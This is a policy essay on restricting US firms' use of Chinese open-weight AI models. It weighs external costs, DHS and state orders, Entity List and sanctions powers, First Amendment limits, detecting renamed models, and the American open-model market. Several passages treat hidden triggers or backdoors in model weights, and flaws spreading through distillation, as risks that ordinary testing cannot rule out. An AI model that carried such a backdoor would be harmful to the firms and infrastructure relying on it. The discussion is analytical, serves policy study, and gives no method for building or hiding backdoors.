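Network equipment needs repairs and software updates, so Huawei stays in contact with its customers for years. Each update gives Huawei a chance to change what the equipment does. A downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer, and the Chinese military apparently relies on this. For one project, IANS reports, it wanted to use models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection.

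DeepSeek therefore couldn't switch off the retailer's copy of V3.2 in a crisis, or turn it into a spying tool with an update. Partly for this reason, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the telecom analogy "genuinely fails" for the weights themselves. The researcher Nathan Lambert similarly writes in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that weights alone can't reveal anything to their creators, though many companies still can't use Qwen or DeepSeek, even on their own machines, because the models are Chinese. But Willison, who quotes Lambert's post, adds that nobody can rule out a backdoor in the code such a model writes, because the developers keep their training data closed.

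The comparison fits much better if the retailer uses DeepSeek's own online service, which arguably gives DeepSeek more control than Huawei has over a tower in Wyoming. Firms that always need the newest model also have to keep going back to the developer. Sharma considers this dependence the real lesson of Huawei, whose power came from being "the supplier everyone must return to".

### Finding the copies

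The chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than Huawei and ZTE equipment. Nobody knew at first how many organisations owned that equipment, but each owner knew where its towers were, and inspectors could visit them. A law firm that subscribes to an AI product may not know that the product runs on Kimi.

Removing Chinese models is therefore likely to involve different costs from removing Huawei equipment. Most of the money for replacing Huawei equipment goes on new hardware and the crews to install it, while a firm removing models might spend more on asking its software suppliers what they use than on replacing what it finds. An order to remove every Chinese model would also miss some copies, because they are much harder to find than radios on a carrier's own towers.

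The risk from a missed copy of a model depends on the threat. A forgotten copy on an isolated server can't send data to China, but if the weights contain a hidden trigger, that unmonitored copy is as dangerous as any other.

### Alternatives, and who depends on the system

Most firms can find an American alternative to a Chinese model more easily than rural carriers could find an alternative to Huawei. The carriers had few other suppliers and would have paid much more to use them, whereas GPT-6 Luna would cost the retailer about the same as DeepSeek's model. A firm that needs to retrain a model or keep its own copy has a harder choice, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

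An alternative also has to be ready when the firm needs it. The Pentagon had several capable American developers to choose from, but until shortly before the dispute Claude was the only model it had authorised for classified work. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said he had warned the Defense Secretary about being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". A company that has already tested a second model can avoid this problem, whichever country its first one comes from.

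The consequences of a failure also differ. A failure of Union's network could leave people in parts of rural Wyoming unable to make a call, while a failure of Airbnb's assistant would make guests wait longer for an answer. None of the three companies that the committees studied runs a power grid or a phone network. Anysphere is the most worrying because other companies use Cursor to write software, and Composer 2 could introduce flaws into systems that matter far more than Cursor itself.

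### The Digital Silk Road

Sharma thinks the comparison works much better in developing countries, where Chinese companies are helping to build the data centres and cloud services around the models. China did the same with phone networks under the Digital Silk Road, its programme of building digital infrastructure abroad.

In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit for a national network, without demanding economic reforms in return. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded very large contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

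Sharma sees the same pattern in AI. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. DeepSeek designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running on the day it came out. A ministry might start with a free model and then find that its servers, engineers and software all depend on Chinese suppliers.

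So far there is clearer evidence of China's ambition than of other countries' dependence on its AI. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Southeast Asia's leading regional models use both American and Chinese base models, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Sharma herself calls the dependence "shallow" for now. It could deepen, but a rule against using Qwen in the United States wouldn't give countries like Ethiopia or Malaysia a better offer than China's.

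### What a firm leaves out of its calculation

A firm can take its own security seriously and still take too much risk from the country's point of view, because some of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call that harm an external cost. Some critics instead warn against firms putting money ahead of security. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Senator Tom Cotton wrote that American companies "should never jeopardize our security for higher profits", according to Semafor.

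Let *S* be what a firm saves each year with a Chinese model, and *p* the additional chance each year that the model causes a serious failure, compared with the model the firm would otherwise use. A failure costs the firm *L* and everyone else *E*. Then:

the firm gains if S > p × L

the country gains if S > p × (L + E)

The firm breaks even when *p* is *S/L*, but the country does so at the lower probability *S/(L + E)*. The figures below are invented to show how much this difference can matter.

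| | Food-delivery chatbot | Power-grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per year, *S* | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Firm's own loss, *L* | $2 million | $20 million |
| Loss to others, *E* | $0.5 million | $2 billion |
| Firm breaks even at | 10% | 1% |
| Country breaks even at | 8% | 0.01% |

If the additional risk is 0.1% a year, the grid operator expects to lose $20,000 a year and save $200,000, so it adopts the model. The expected loss to the country is about $2 million a year, ten times the saving. At the same risk, the expected loss from the delivery company's chatbot is only $2,500, and both the company and the country gain.

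How a firm uses the model matters more than what type of firm it is. If the grid operator uses the model only to summarise meeting minutes, *E* is close to zero. If the model helps control the electricity supply, the country needs the additional risk to be below one in 10,000, and no ordinary test can show that a hidden trigger is that unlikely.

*E* also depends on how many other firms use the same model. One broken delivery chatbot is a nuisance, but if a trigger disabled thousands of companies' customer service on the same day, customers couldn't simply turn to a competitor. However, *E* shouldn't include attacks like the one on the South Korean banks, because a hacker can use DeepSeek's model whether or not an American firm does.

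The firm can save more than the country does. If $100,000 of the firm's $200,000 saving would have been profit for OpenAI, the country saves only the other $100,000, and both of its break-even probabilities halve.

### Is it cheaper to act now or wait?

If the government restricts the models now, firms certainly lose their savings. If it waits, they keep the savings, but the country may suffer harm and then have to pay for a larger removal. Suppose it will learn within three years whether the models are dangerous. If *q* is the chance that they are, restricting them now is cheaper when:

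q × (later removal cost + harm before removal) > savings lost by acting now + removal cost now

Suppose 1,000 firms use Chinese models, each saves $100,000 a year, and the number of firms doubles every year. After three years, there would be 8,000 firms, and they would have saved $700 million in total. Suppose also that nine in ten firms can switch for $10,000 each, while the rest have embedded models like DoorDash's that take ten engineers six months to replace. At an annual salary of $200,000 per engineer, each of those replacements would cost $1 million. Removal would then cost an average of $109,000 per firm, or $109 million in total now and $872 million in three years.

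The government should then act now only if *q* is above 93%:

($700 million + $109 million) ÷ $872 million ≈ 93%

This calculation assumes that the models do no harm before the government removes them. Changing one or two assumptions gives very different answers.

| Firms with embedded models | Growth in use | Harm before removal | Act now if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | doubles yearly | none | 93% |
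| 10% | none | none | never worthwhile |
| 50% | doubles yearly | none | 30% |
| 10% | doubles yearly | $10 billion | 7% |

The same rule explains why waiting was a worse choice with Huawei. In the earlier example, a carrier saved $4 million by buying from Huawei, and replacing the network halfway through its life wasted about $6 million. Acting before the purchase was cheaper if the chance of having to remove the equipment was above 67%, even if the equipment caused no harm.

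Models also age much faster than phone networks. With a year's notice, many firms could change supplier at their next upgrade, when they would have to do most of the testing anyway, so the $872 million estimate may be too high. But it leaves out the cost of finding the models, which could be considerable for firms that don't know what their suppliers use. The estimate of the savings may also be too low if a restriction lets closed suppliers charge more. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies warned in a July letter that broad restrictions could reduce competition, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models because they sell chips or cloud services to people who run them, but the effect on competition is real.

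The most important unknown is how much harm the models could do before anyone removes them, which varies enormously from one use to another. Suppose again that a delivery company uses a chatbot that is easy to replace, while a grid operator uses a model that is embedded in its systems. If a dangerous model causes one failure before its removal, acting now is cheaper for the chatbot only if *q* is above 24%, but for the grid the threshold is 0.08%. Two officials who disagree about whether *q* is 1% or 10% could therefore still agree to remove the model from the grid and leave the chatbot in place.

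## What would restrictions or a ban achieve, and at what cost?

The US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their computers, but it hasn't forbidden private firms to use Chinese models in their ordinary business. Proposals to go further range from requiring firms to disclose which models they use to banning the models. The narrow measures place little burden on firms and mostly protect government data. A general ban would also protect firms from flaws in the weights. But companies like Airbnb would comply long before anyone found the renamed copies that most worry the House chairmen.

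### Disclosing the base model

On 20 November 2026, the day the House committees published their report, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule. At the start of December, the administration had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions over distillation but had not restricted private firms' use of their models.

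A guest would learn little from a notice that Airbnb uses Qwen. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses "only a limited number" of Chinese models and runs them through US-based providers, and who hosts a model matters more for a guest's privacy than the model's name. A company that sends everything to DeepSeek's own service could publish the same notice as one that runs V3.2 on its own machines. Unless a disclosure rule also required firms to name the host, it could shame some of them out of fairly safe uses.

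The House committees want more detail. Smalley reports that their twelve recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. For the furniture retailer's complaint system, the list might name the exact version of DeepSeek V3.2, its host and whoever fine-tuned it. The list should also name any model whose outputs were used in training, because flaws can spread that way, as they did from R1 to a Llama model.

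Such a list saves time when somebody finds a problem, though it doesn't make a model safer. In December 2021, researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that keeps software logs, and many companies didn't know which of their products contained it. If CAISI found a hidden trigger in one version of Qwen, a law firm with complete lists could check its software in an afternoon. Without them, it would have to write to every supplier and hope each one knew the answer. But the seller writes the list, and a careless or dishonest seller can leave Qwen out.

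### Government testing

CAISI already tests some Chinese models, and the House committees want systematic evaluations of them. Public testing is efficient because everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same file, so one laboratory can test it for thousands of firms. Fine-tuning reduces this advantage because the retailer's customised version is no longer exactly the model CAISI tested.

CAISI's results aren't binding, so a firm can use a model that did badly or one that CAISI has never tested. But firms can use the results to see which models are easy to hijack, and CAISI could fill some of the gaps in its published work cheaply. If it repeated CrowdStrike's experiment on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and each of the 30,250 responses ran to 5,000 tokens, the output would cost about $91 at DeepSeek's off-peak price. Scoring the code would cost more, but money is not the obstacle. Such a test would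 still miss a rare hidden trigger.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for more than voluntary tests. It rejects a ban on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, as developers of closed models should. The US government could hardly enforce this against a Chinese developer. In practice the duty would fall on American hosts such as AWS, which could refuse to offer a model that didn't meet the standard, but it would not cover firms that run their own copies.

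### Keeping the models out of government

#### The DeepSeek order

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, but not the agencies' national security systems. An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days if it has a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential function. DHS dated the order 24 July. If the 60 days ran from then, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order.

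DHS's reasons mostly concern the data that DeepSeek's own service collects. For local copies of the models, DHS cites possible malware or other vulnerabilities. The evidence for these is much weaker, though an agency that handles tax records can reasonably be more cautious than a furniture shop.

The order also names only one developer, DeepSeek, so it would not stop the government from using an Alibaba model. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used one to help people search proposed federal regulations, according to AsiaOne.

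The No Adversarial AI Act would create a public list of AI systems from foreign adversaries, according to The Washington Times (2025), which also reported support from one Republican and one Democratic senator. Federal agencies could not use the listed systems without approval from Congress and the White House budget office, MeriTalk reported. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China, introduced the bill in June 2025 with the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. In October 2026, Moolenaar was still describing what it would do "if passed", in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

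#### Contractors and the military

DHS issued its order under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the same law lets the Defense Department exclude suppliers from defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence exclude them from intelligence agencies. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that a law passed in December 2025 had already targeted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

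Orders under the 2018 law also apply to companies that sell to the government. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that contractors and all their subcontractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. The rule covers what a contractor supplies and what it uses to perform the contract. If our retailer sold desks to a federal office in Columbus and used DeepSeek to summarise the office's complaints about them, it might well be breaking the rule, though it could use the same model for other customers' complaints.

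The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed a broader contract clause. The first draft required "American AI Systems" without defining them, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The revised version asks contractors to use models from US companies as far as possible. It allows incidental foreign parts, including open-source components, but bars core models developed by entities under an adversary government's influence or control (Holland & Knight, 2026). This rule could be hard to apply to models like Cursor's Composer 2. Moonshot trained the base, but Anysphere, which now belongs to SpaceX, says it did about three-quarters of the computing, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the core model is Chinese.

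Smalley reports that the House committees want to bar China-developed models from all federal contract work. That would at least make clear that the work can't involve models such as Qwen and Kimi, which DHS's order leaves out.

#### The states

Some states moved earlier. On 11 February 2025, Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks, citing Chinese government access to data and studies that had found security flaws, including unencrypted transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The executive branches of Texas and New York also acted. That month, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models.

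These early measures aimed to stop employees from pasting residents' records into DeepSeek's app, and a device ban does that quite well. It does much less when a state agency buys software from a vendor that uses Qwen. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes such third-party products as a major tracking problem for the federal order too.

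### Keeping them out of critical infrastructure

Another House recommendation would bar China-developed models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This would apply to private companies such as power utilities, but only for certain tasks. Of the proposed restrictions, it best fits the external-cost argument, because a power grid failure harms many people besides the grid's operator.

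The benefit depends on how well the rule defines the function it covers. If it covered everything a power company does, the company couldn't use Qwen to summarise meeting minutes, a restriction that would add almost no security. A rule limited to software that opens and closes circuit breakers would miss an assistant that tells a human operator which breaker to open. A sensible test would be whether a wrong or malicious answer could interrupt the power supply before a person had a realistic chance to notice it.

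Enforcement would be easier in some industries than in others. Large American power companies already have to meet mandatory cybersecurity standards and submit to audits, so auditors could add a question about AI models. Small water utilities have less oversight and fewer staff who could answer such a question. Both would depend on their suppliers for the information, so a reliable bill of materials is nearly a precondition for this rule.

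Barring Chinese models from power grids would cost most firms nothing, since they don't run a grid. Grid operators can usually use an American model instead, and the difference in price is small compared with the damage from a blackout. The strongest reason for the rule is that Chinese models could contain hidden triggers, which ordinary tests can't rule out. Excluding those models removes that particular risk.

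### Which law could impose a general ban?

A general ban would stop the retailer, Airbnb and every other business from using Chinese models, however they run them. The recommendations Smalley lists don't go that far, but officials have publicly discussed several legal tools that could move policy toward a ban. These tools differ a good deal in what they would prohibit.

#### The Entity List

In 2025 the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article that draws on Axios. The list restricts what people may export to a listed company, and downloading a file from that company isn't an export to it. The article is therefore wrong to claim that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

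If the Commerce Department added Moonshot to the Entity List, an American company would need a licence to sell chips or send controlled technology to Moonshot, but it could still download Moonshot's model, Kimi. Zhipu is already on the list, yet AWS and other American companies host its models. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that the weights of a listed company's model are publicly available.

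Listing a developer could make its next model harder to train, and cautious lawyers might tell their companies to avoid that developer. But listing does little to stop firms using existing models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October 2026.

#### Commerce's powers over foreign technology

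Commerce has a power that fits better. It can prohibit transactions in information technology designed, developed or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, but only if it finds that the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Installing and using a product both count as transactions under the rules, so the power could in principle cover a copy of Qwen on the retailer's own server.

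Commerce used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies that Americans had already installed. It didn't penalise people who kept using the software, and it didn't need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded model keeps working without them, so Commerce would have to forbid the use of Kimi to have the same effect. That would mean policing thousands of companies instead of one supplier.

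Lawfare contributor Joe Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish their weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A restriction on use could start with the obvious ones, the big cloud companies and Hugging Face, which host the models. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If AWS and its competitors dropped these models, the retailer would probably switch models within weeks, since running a large one itself would cost over $25,000 a month. A determined engineer could still download the weights from a website abroad.

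#### Sanctions and new legislation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", Lawfare reports. Americans generally can't do business with a company under full blocking sanctions, so if Moonshot were sanctioned, AWS could not sign the agreement with it that K3's licence requires. It is much less clear that running a sanctioned company's model file, under a licence that requires no payment, counts as doing business with that company. Airbnb had paid Alibaba nothing, so there would be no payment to block.

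Congress could settle these doubts by passing a law that names the developers it covers, defines what counts as a derivative model, exempts researchers and gives firms time to switch. Such a law would also stand up better in court than agency action that extends a power Congress granted before language models could be downloaded. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology.

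### Are published weights speech?

Opponents of a ban can argue that it violates the First Amendment, which protects the right to publish and receive information. In 2000, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned a Cleveland law professor who wanted to post encryption software on his website. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. A researcher in Ohio who wants to download DeepSeek's models can claim First Amendment rights, even though DeepSeek can't because it is a foreign company operating from Hangzhou.

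Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. People don't read the 2.8 trillion numbers in Moonshot's model to learn the company's views, and most firms download weights to use as a tool. But researchers do study weights and publish altered versions to make a point, as Perplexity did when it retrained R1 to answer censored questions.

Whether a ban survived in court would depend on the government's reasons for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market, relying on the danger that China would collect data about Americans. That reason applies to DeepSeek's own service but not to a copy of its model running on American servers. If the government justified a ban by the models' slant on Taiwan, it would be restricting them for the content of their output, which American courts rarely allow. Insecure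 code and hidden triggers would be a much safer justification, because they concern what the software does.

The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology are also limited because they rest on an emergency law that doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". In 2020, a federal judge blocked an attempt to ban TikTok downloads partly for that reason.

These objections are strongest against a rule that takes weights off Hugging Face, but weak against one that stops utilities from letting Qwen control a substation, or one that stops federal agencies from buying it. A ban on all business use falls somewhere between, and a court might well uphold it if researchers and journalists could still download the models.

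### Could a regulator find a renamed model?

Suppose Congress bans Chinese AI models after a small company in Austin had already downloaded one, a Qwen model, fine-tuned it on warehouse records and named it StockSense. The company sells access to a logistics firm, which has built StockSense into a delivery planner, and a furniture retailer subscribes to the planner.

The retailer doesn't know it is breaking the law. Its invoice names the logistics firm, whose records name StockSense. Alibaba received no payment, so the banks have nothing to report. Hugging Face may have a record of the original download, but thousands of people download Qwen models without putting them in a product. Only the company in Austin knows which model it used, and even its managers may not be sure if the programmer who chose Qwen has left.

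An inspector who could demand the weights would have a good chance of finding out whether a model was built on Qwen. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves the model's structure alone, so a comparison with published Qwen models would probably show a match. An inspector with only a subscription would have to infer the model's origin from its output, such as unusual phrases or what it says about sensitive topics, and fine-tuning can change both.

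Such guesses produce too many false accusations when most products are innocent. Suppose a test flags 90% of products that contain a Chinese model and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 20,000 products, 1,000 contain one:

correct accusations = 90% × 1,000 = 900

false accusations = 5% × 19,000 = 950

More than half the accusations would be false. The test could still help an inspector decide whose weights to demand, but it couldn't support a fine on its own.

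Luck can also reveal which model a product is built on, as it did when Cursor left Kimi's identifier in Composer 2's traffic. A company trying to evade a ban would rename the identifier first, which takes a few minutes.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which models derived from Chinese ones count as Chinese. AsiaOne reports that Thomson Reuters told Reuters it had "substantially retrained" its Qwen-based model. Another company might train an American base model only on Qwen's answers, so the product would contain none of Qwen's weights but might reproduce some of its behaviour. Banning models trained this way would catch some American models, because Western laboratories also train on Chinese outputs, while allowing them would leave open one of the routes by which R1's flaws spread.

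A ban would still reduce use. Airbnb and AWS have lawyers and would comply without being inspected, and large customers would require their suppliers to promise in writing that they use no Chinese models. A supplier that lied would risk a lawsuit and perhaps prosecution. The ban would therefore remove much of the visible use, especially on commercial hosts. It would be least effective against small vendors and forgotten copies, where the chairmen's worry about traceability is most justified.

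### What would a general ban cost?

A rough upper estimate of the lost savings follows from Menlo Ventures' average prices. Chinese models handle about 17% of American companies' tokens, at $0.13 per million, while closed models cost $0.70. If all that work moved to closed models at the average price, firms' total spending on models would rise by:

17% × ($0.70 − $0.13) ÷ $0.59 ≈ 16%

The $0.59 is the average price across all the tokens companies use now. If American firms spend $35 billion a year on models, roughly Nagle and Yue's estimate for the 2025 market, the increase would be about $5.7 billion a year. That is more than the estimated total cost of replacing small carriers' Huawei and ZTE equipment.

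The true figure is probably much lower, because firms would look for another cheap model. The retailer could move to GPT-6 Luna for about the same price. Its main cost would be $3,200 of a programmer's time to test the new model, as much as it would spend on DeepSeek's tokens in nineteen years. Other firms could move to American open-weight models, though these are weaker than the best Chinese ones at demanding work.

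A ban could also raise prices for firms that have never used a Chinese model. Closed models account for about 96% of spending, so if weaker competition let their developers charge 5% more, total spending would rise by almost 5%. It is uncertain how much Chinese models hold prices down, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another. But OpenAI already sells Luna for less than DeepSeek's cheapest current model, and a ban would give it one less reason to keep that price low.

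#### Start-ups, researchers and foreign rivals

Restrictions or a ban would burden some firms more than others. If Lindy, the start-up that left Anthropic for DeepSeek, couldn't find another cheap model, it might have to raise its prices or lay people off. Anysphere would have to rebuild Composer 2 on a different base model. Airbnb would hardly notice the price difference on its case summaries.

Researchers would lose models they can inspect and alter. In Dunivin's data, about one in eleven of the 2026 papers without a visible link to China used a Chinese open-weight model. Some research on these models is about safety, and a careless ban could make it illegal for a company to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment on R1's successors. An exemption for research would fix this if it covered companies as well as universities.

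Under a US ban, firms abroad could still save money by using these models. A booking company in Lyon could keep using Qwen while Airbnb looked for a replacement, and a company in Pune could build a programming tool on the latest Kimi when Cursor could not. The harm to Cursor would be more serious, because its customers compare it directly with its rivals and can switch in a day. Hackers abroad would also still have their copies of the models.

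### The industry letter of July 2026

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations made several of these objections in July 2026. Their open letter warned the government against broad restrictions on open models, Lawfare reports. According to Tech Policy Press, they were responding to hints from officials that the government would retaliate for alleged distillation with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models.

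The three best-known signatories have a good deal to lose from restrictions on open models. Nvidia and Microsoft earn money when firms run these models, and Meta, which publishes its own weights, would worry about any precedent for restricting them. But a ban limited to Chinese models would also remove Qwen and Kimi, which are among the strongest competitors to Nvidia's and Meta's own open-weight models, Nemotron and Muse Glimmer. That the companies still opposed broad restrictions suggests that they expect to earn more from a large market for open models than from a protected one, or don't trust Washington to restrict only Chinese models.

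The letter's argument about competition is a good case against banning open models, whatever the motives behind it, but as Tech Policy Press points out, it doesn't justify exempting them from safety rules. On security, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely, and for dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims. That is persuasive about the Entity List, which wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the models. It is less persuasive against a narrow rule for power grids, because the market can stay competitive without Qwen in substations.

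### The case for a clear rule

Supporters of a ban can point out that advice has failed before. Carriers like Union Wireless bought from Huawei despite the 2012 warning and changed course only when the FCC and Congress put their subsidies at risk. Disclosure and published test results are also forms of advice, and Montgomery, the Washington analyst who expects companies to ignore security to save money, would predict that they will fail too.

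A ban can also get companies to switch when none would do so alone. Every company in a market might accept slightly more expensive software if its competitors did too, but the first to give up Qwen would pay more than the rest, so none does. Meanwhile, an American developer that might have spent $300 million on an open-weight model sees customers choosing a free Chinese one and spends the money on something else. A ban with a fixed date makes everyone switch together and gives the developer confidence that it will have customers. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for a good American alternative before restricting the Chinese models, because the alternative won't appear until firms have to buy it.

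Firms might even welcome the certainty of a clear rule. At present, a company can adopt Kimi legally and then receive a letter from two committee chairmen asking for its internal messages. A start-up choosing a base model has to guess whether Washington will still tolerate it in two years, and the more the start-up builds on that model, the more it stands to lose if it guesses wrong.

This argument has some merit, and its point about everyone switching together is better than the ban's critics usually allow, but "only a clear rule creates demand" is too strong. DoorDash and Airbnb already want cheap models they can customise, and they would presumably use an American one if it were as good. A ban would also free up less demand than the token counts suggest. American companies spend about 3.6% of their model budgets on Chinese models, or $1.3 billion out of $35 billion, and much of that goes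 to hosts rather than developers. Many firms would spend that money on Luna or Gemini instead, since a ban on Chinese models doesn't require anyone to choose an open one. The developer with $300 million to invest would therefore be free of Chinese competitors, but it still wouldn't know how to earn the money back from a model it gives away.

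## Can incentives produce domestic open models that firms would choose?

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China reported that the United States had no competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands". Eleven days later Amazon released Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter open-weight model that is nearly as good as the best Chinese one. Some American companies will evidently publish strong models for their own reasons. But a firm that builds a product on Ergo needs to know whether Amazon will release a successor.

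### How good are the American models?

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with seven other open-weight models. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the table are programming tests that Amazon ran itself. AutomationBench-AA tests professional work, and its results come from an independent leaderboard.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
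| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, China | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |
| Beam | Reflection AI, US | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Ergo comes second to Kimi on all three tests, but it beats Kimi by 65.4 to 58.6 on a separate, private programming test that Amazon built from its own work. Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data, but a test drawn from Amazon's business may still suit Amazon's model.

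The House committees wrote that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones, but that ranking is out of date. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, puts Ergo at about 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s on Artificial Analysis's current Intelligence Index, where GLM-5.3 scores 32.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier closed models had reached an open model's score, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale from year to year. On 3 December, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind, or about three months behind K3.1 Pro. Ergo scores higher than July's Kimi K3, whose score a closed model had matched by late April. K3.1 Pro is the only Chinese model in these comparisons that scores higher than Ergo.

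It is less certain how far both trail the closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, another 2026 analysis, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for.

Most of the other American models are smaller or older. OpenAI released GPT-OSS, with about 120 billion weights, in August 2025. The start-up Arcee began releasing its Trinity Large models, with 400 billion weights, in January 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Both come under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses the same licence for its Olmo models and also publishes their training data and code. Amazon's terms for Ergo are stricter and include revenue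 sharing and a list of forbidden uses.

An American lead doesn't last long either. In May, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion weights, was the best American open-weight model, nine points ahead of Google's Gemma 4 in Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026). Six months later it came last in all three columns of the table. Nvidia released the newer Nemotron 4 Super on the same day as Ergo, but Amazon's comparison doesn't include it.

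### Why don't more companies publish their best models?

A company that gives away a model lets thousands of firms save money but receives little of the saving, and it may lose customers of its own. Suppose an AI laboratory spends $300 million to develop a model. It could earn $400 million, after serving costs, by selling the model as a closed service. If it publishes the weights instead, other hosts will sell the model for little more than the cost of computing, and the laboratory will earn only $80 million.

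The chip maker has few AI customers to lose and would earn $100 million from a closed service. If it published the model instead, other companies would buy an extra $1 billion of chips to run it, and the chip maker would earn $500 million from those sales.

| | Result if closed | Result if published |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | $100 million profit | $220 million loss |
| Chip maker | $200 million loss | $200 million profit |

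These figures are invented, but they show why Nvidia publishes Nemotron while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Nvidia's real gain is harder to estimate, because much of the world already runs Chinese models on Nvidia chips. Nemotron helps Nvidia only if it creates new demand for its chips or keeps customers from moving to models designed for rival chips.

Amazon sells both computing and chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips and that running the model elsewhere may be difficult at first. Amazon also hosts Kimi and DeepSeek models, so it could earn money from customers who want open weights without building an open model of its own. But according to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about depending on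 China for it.

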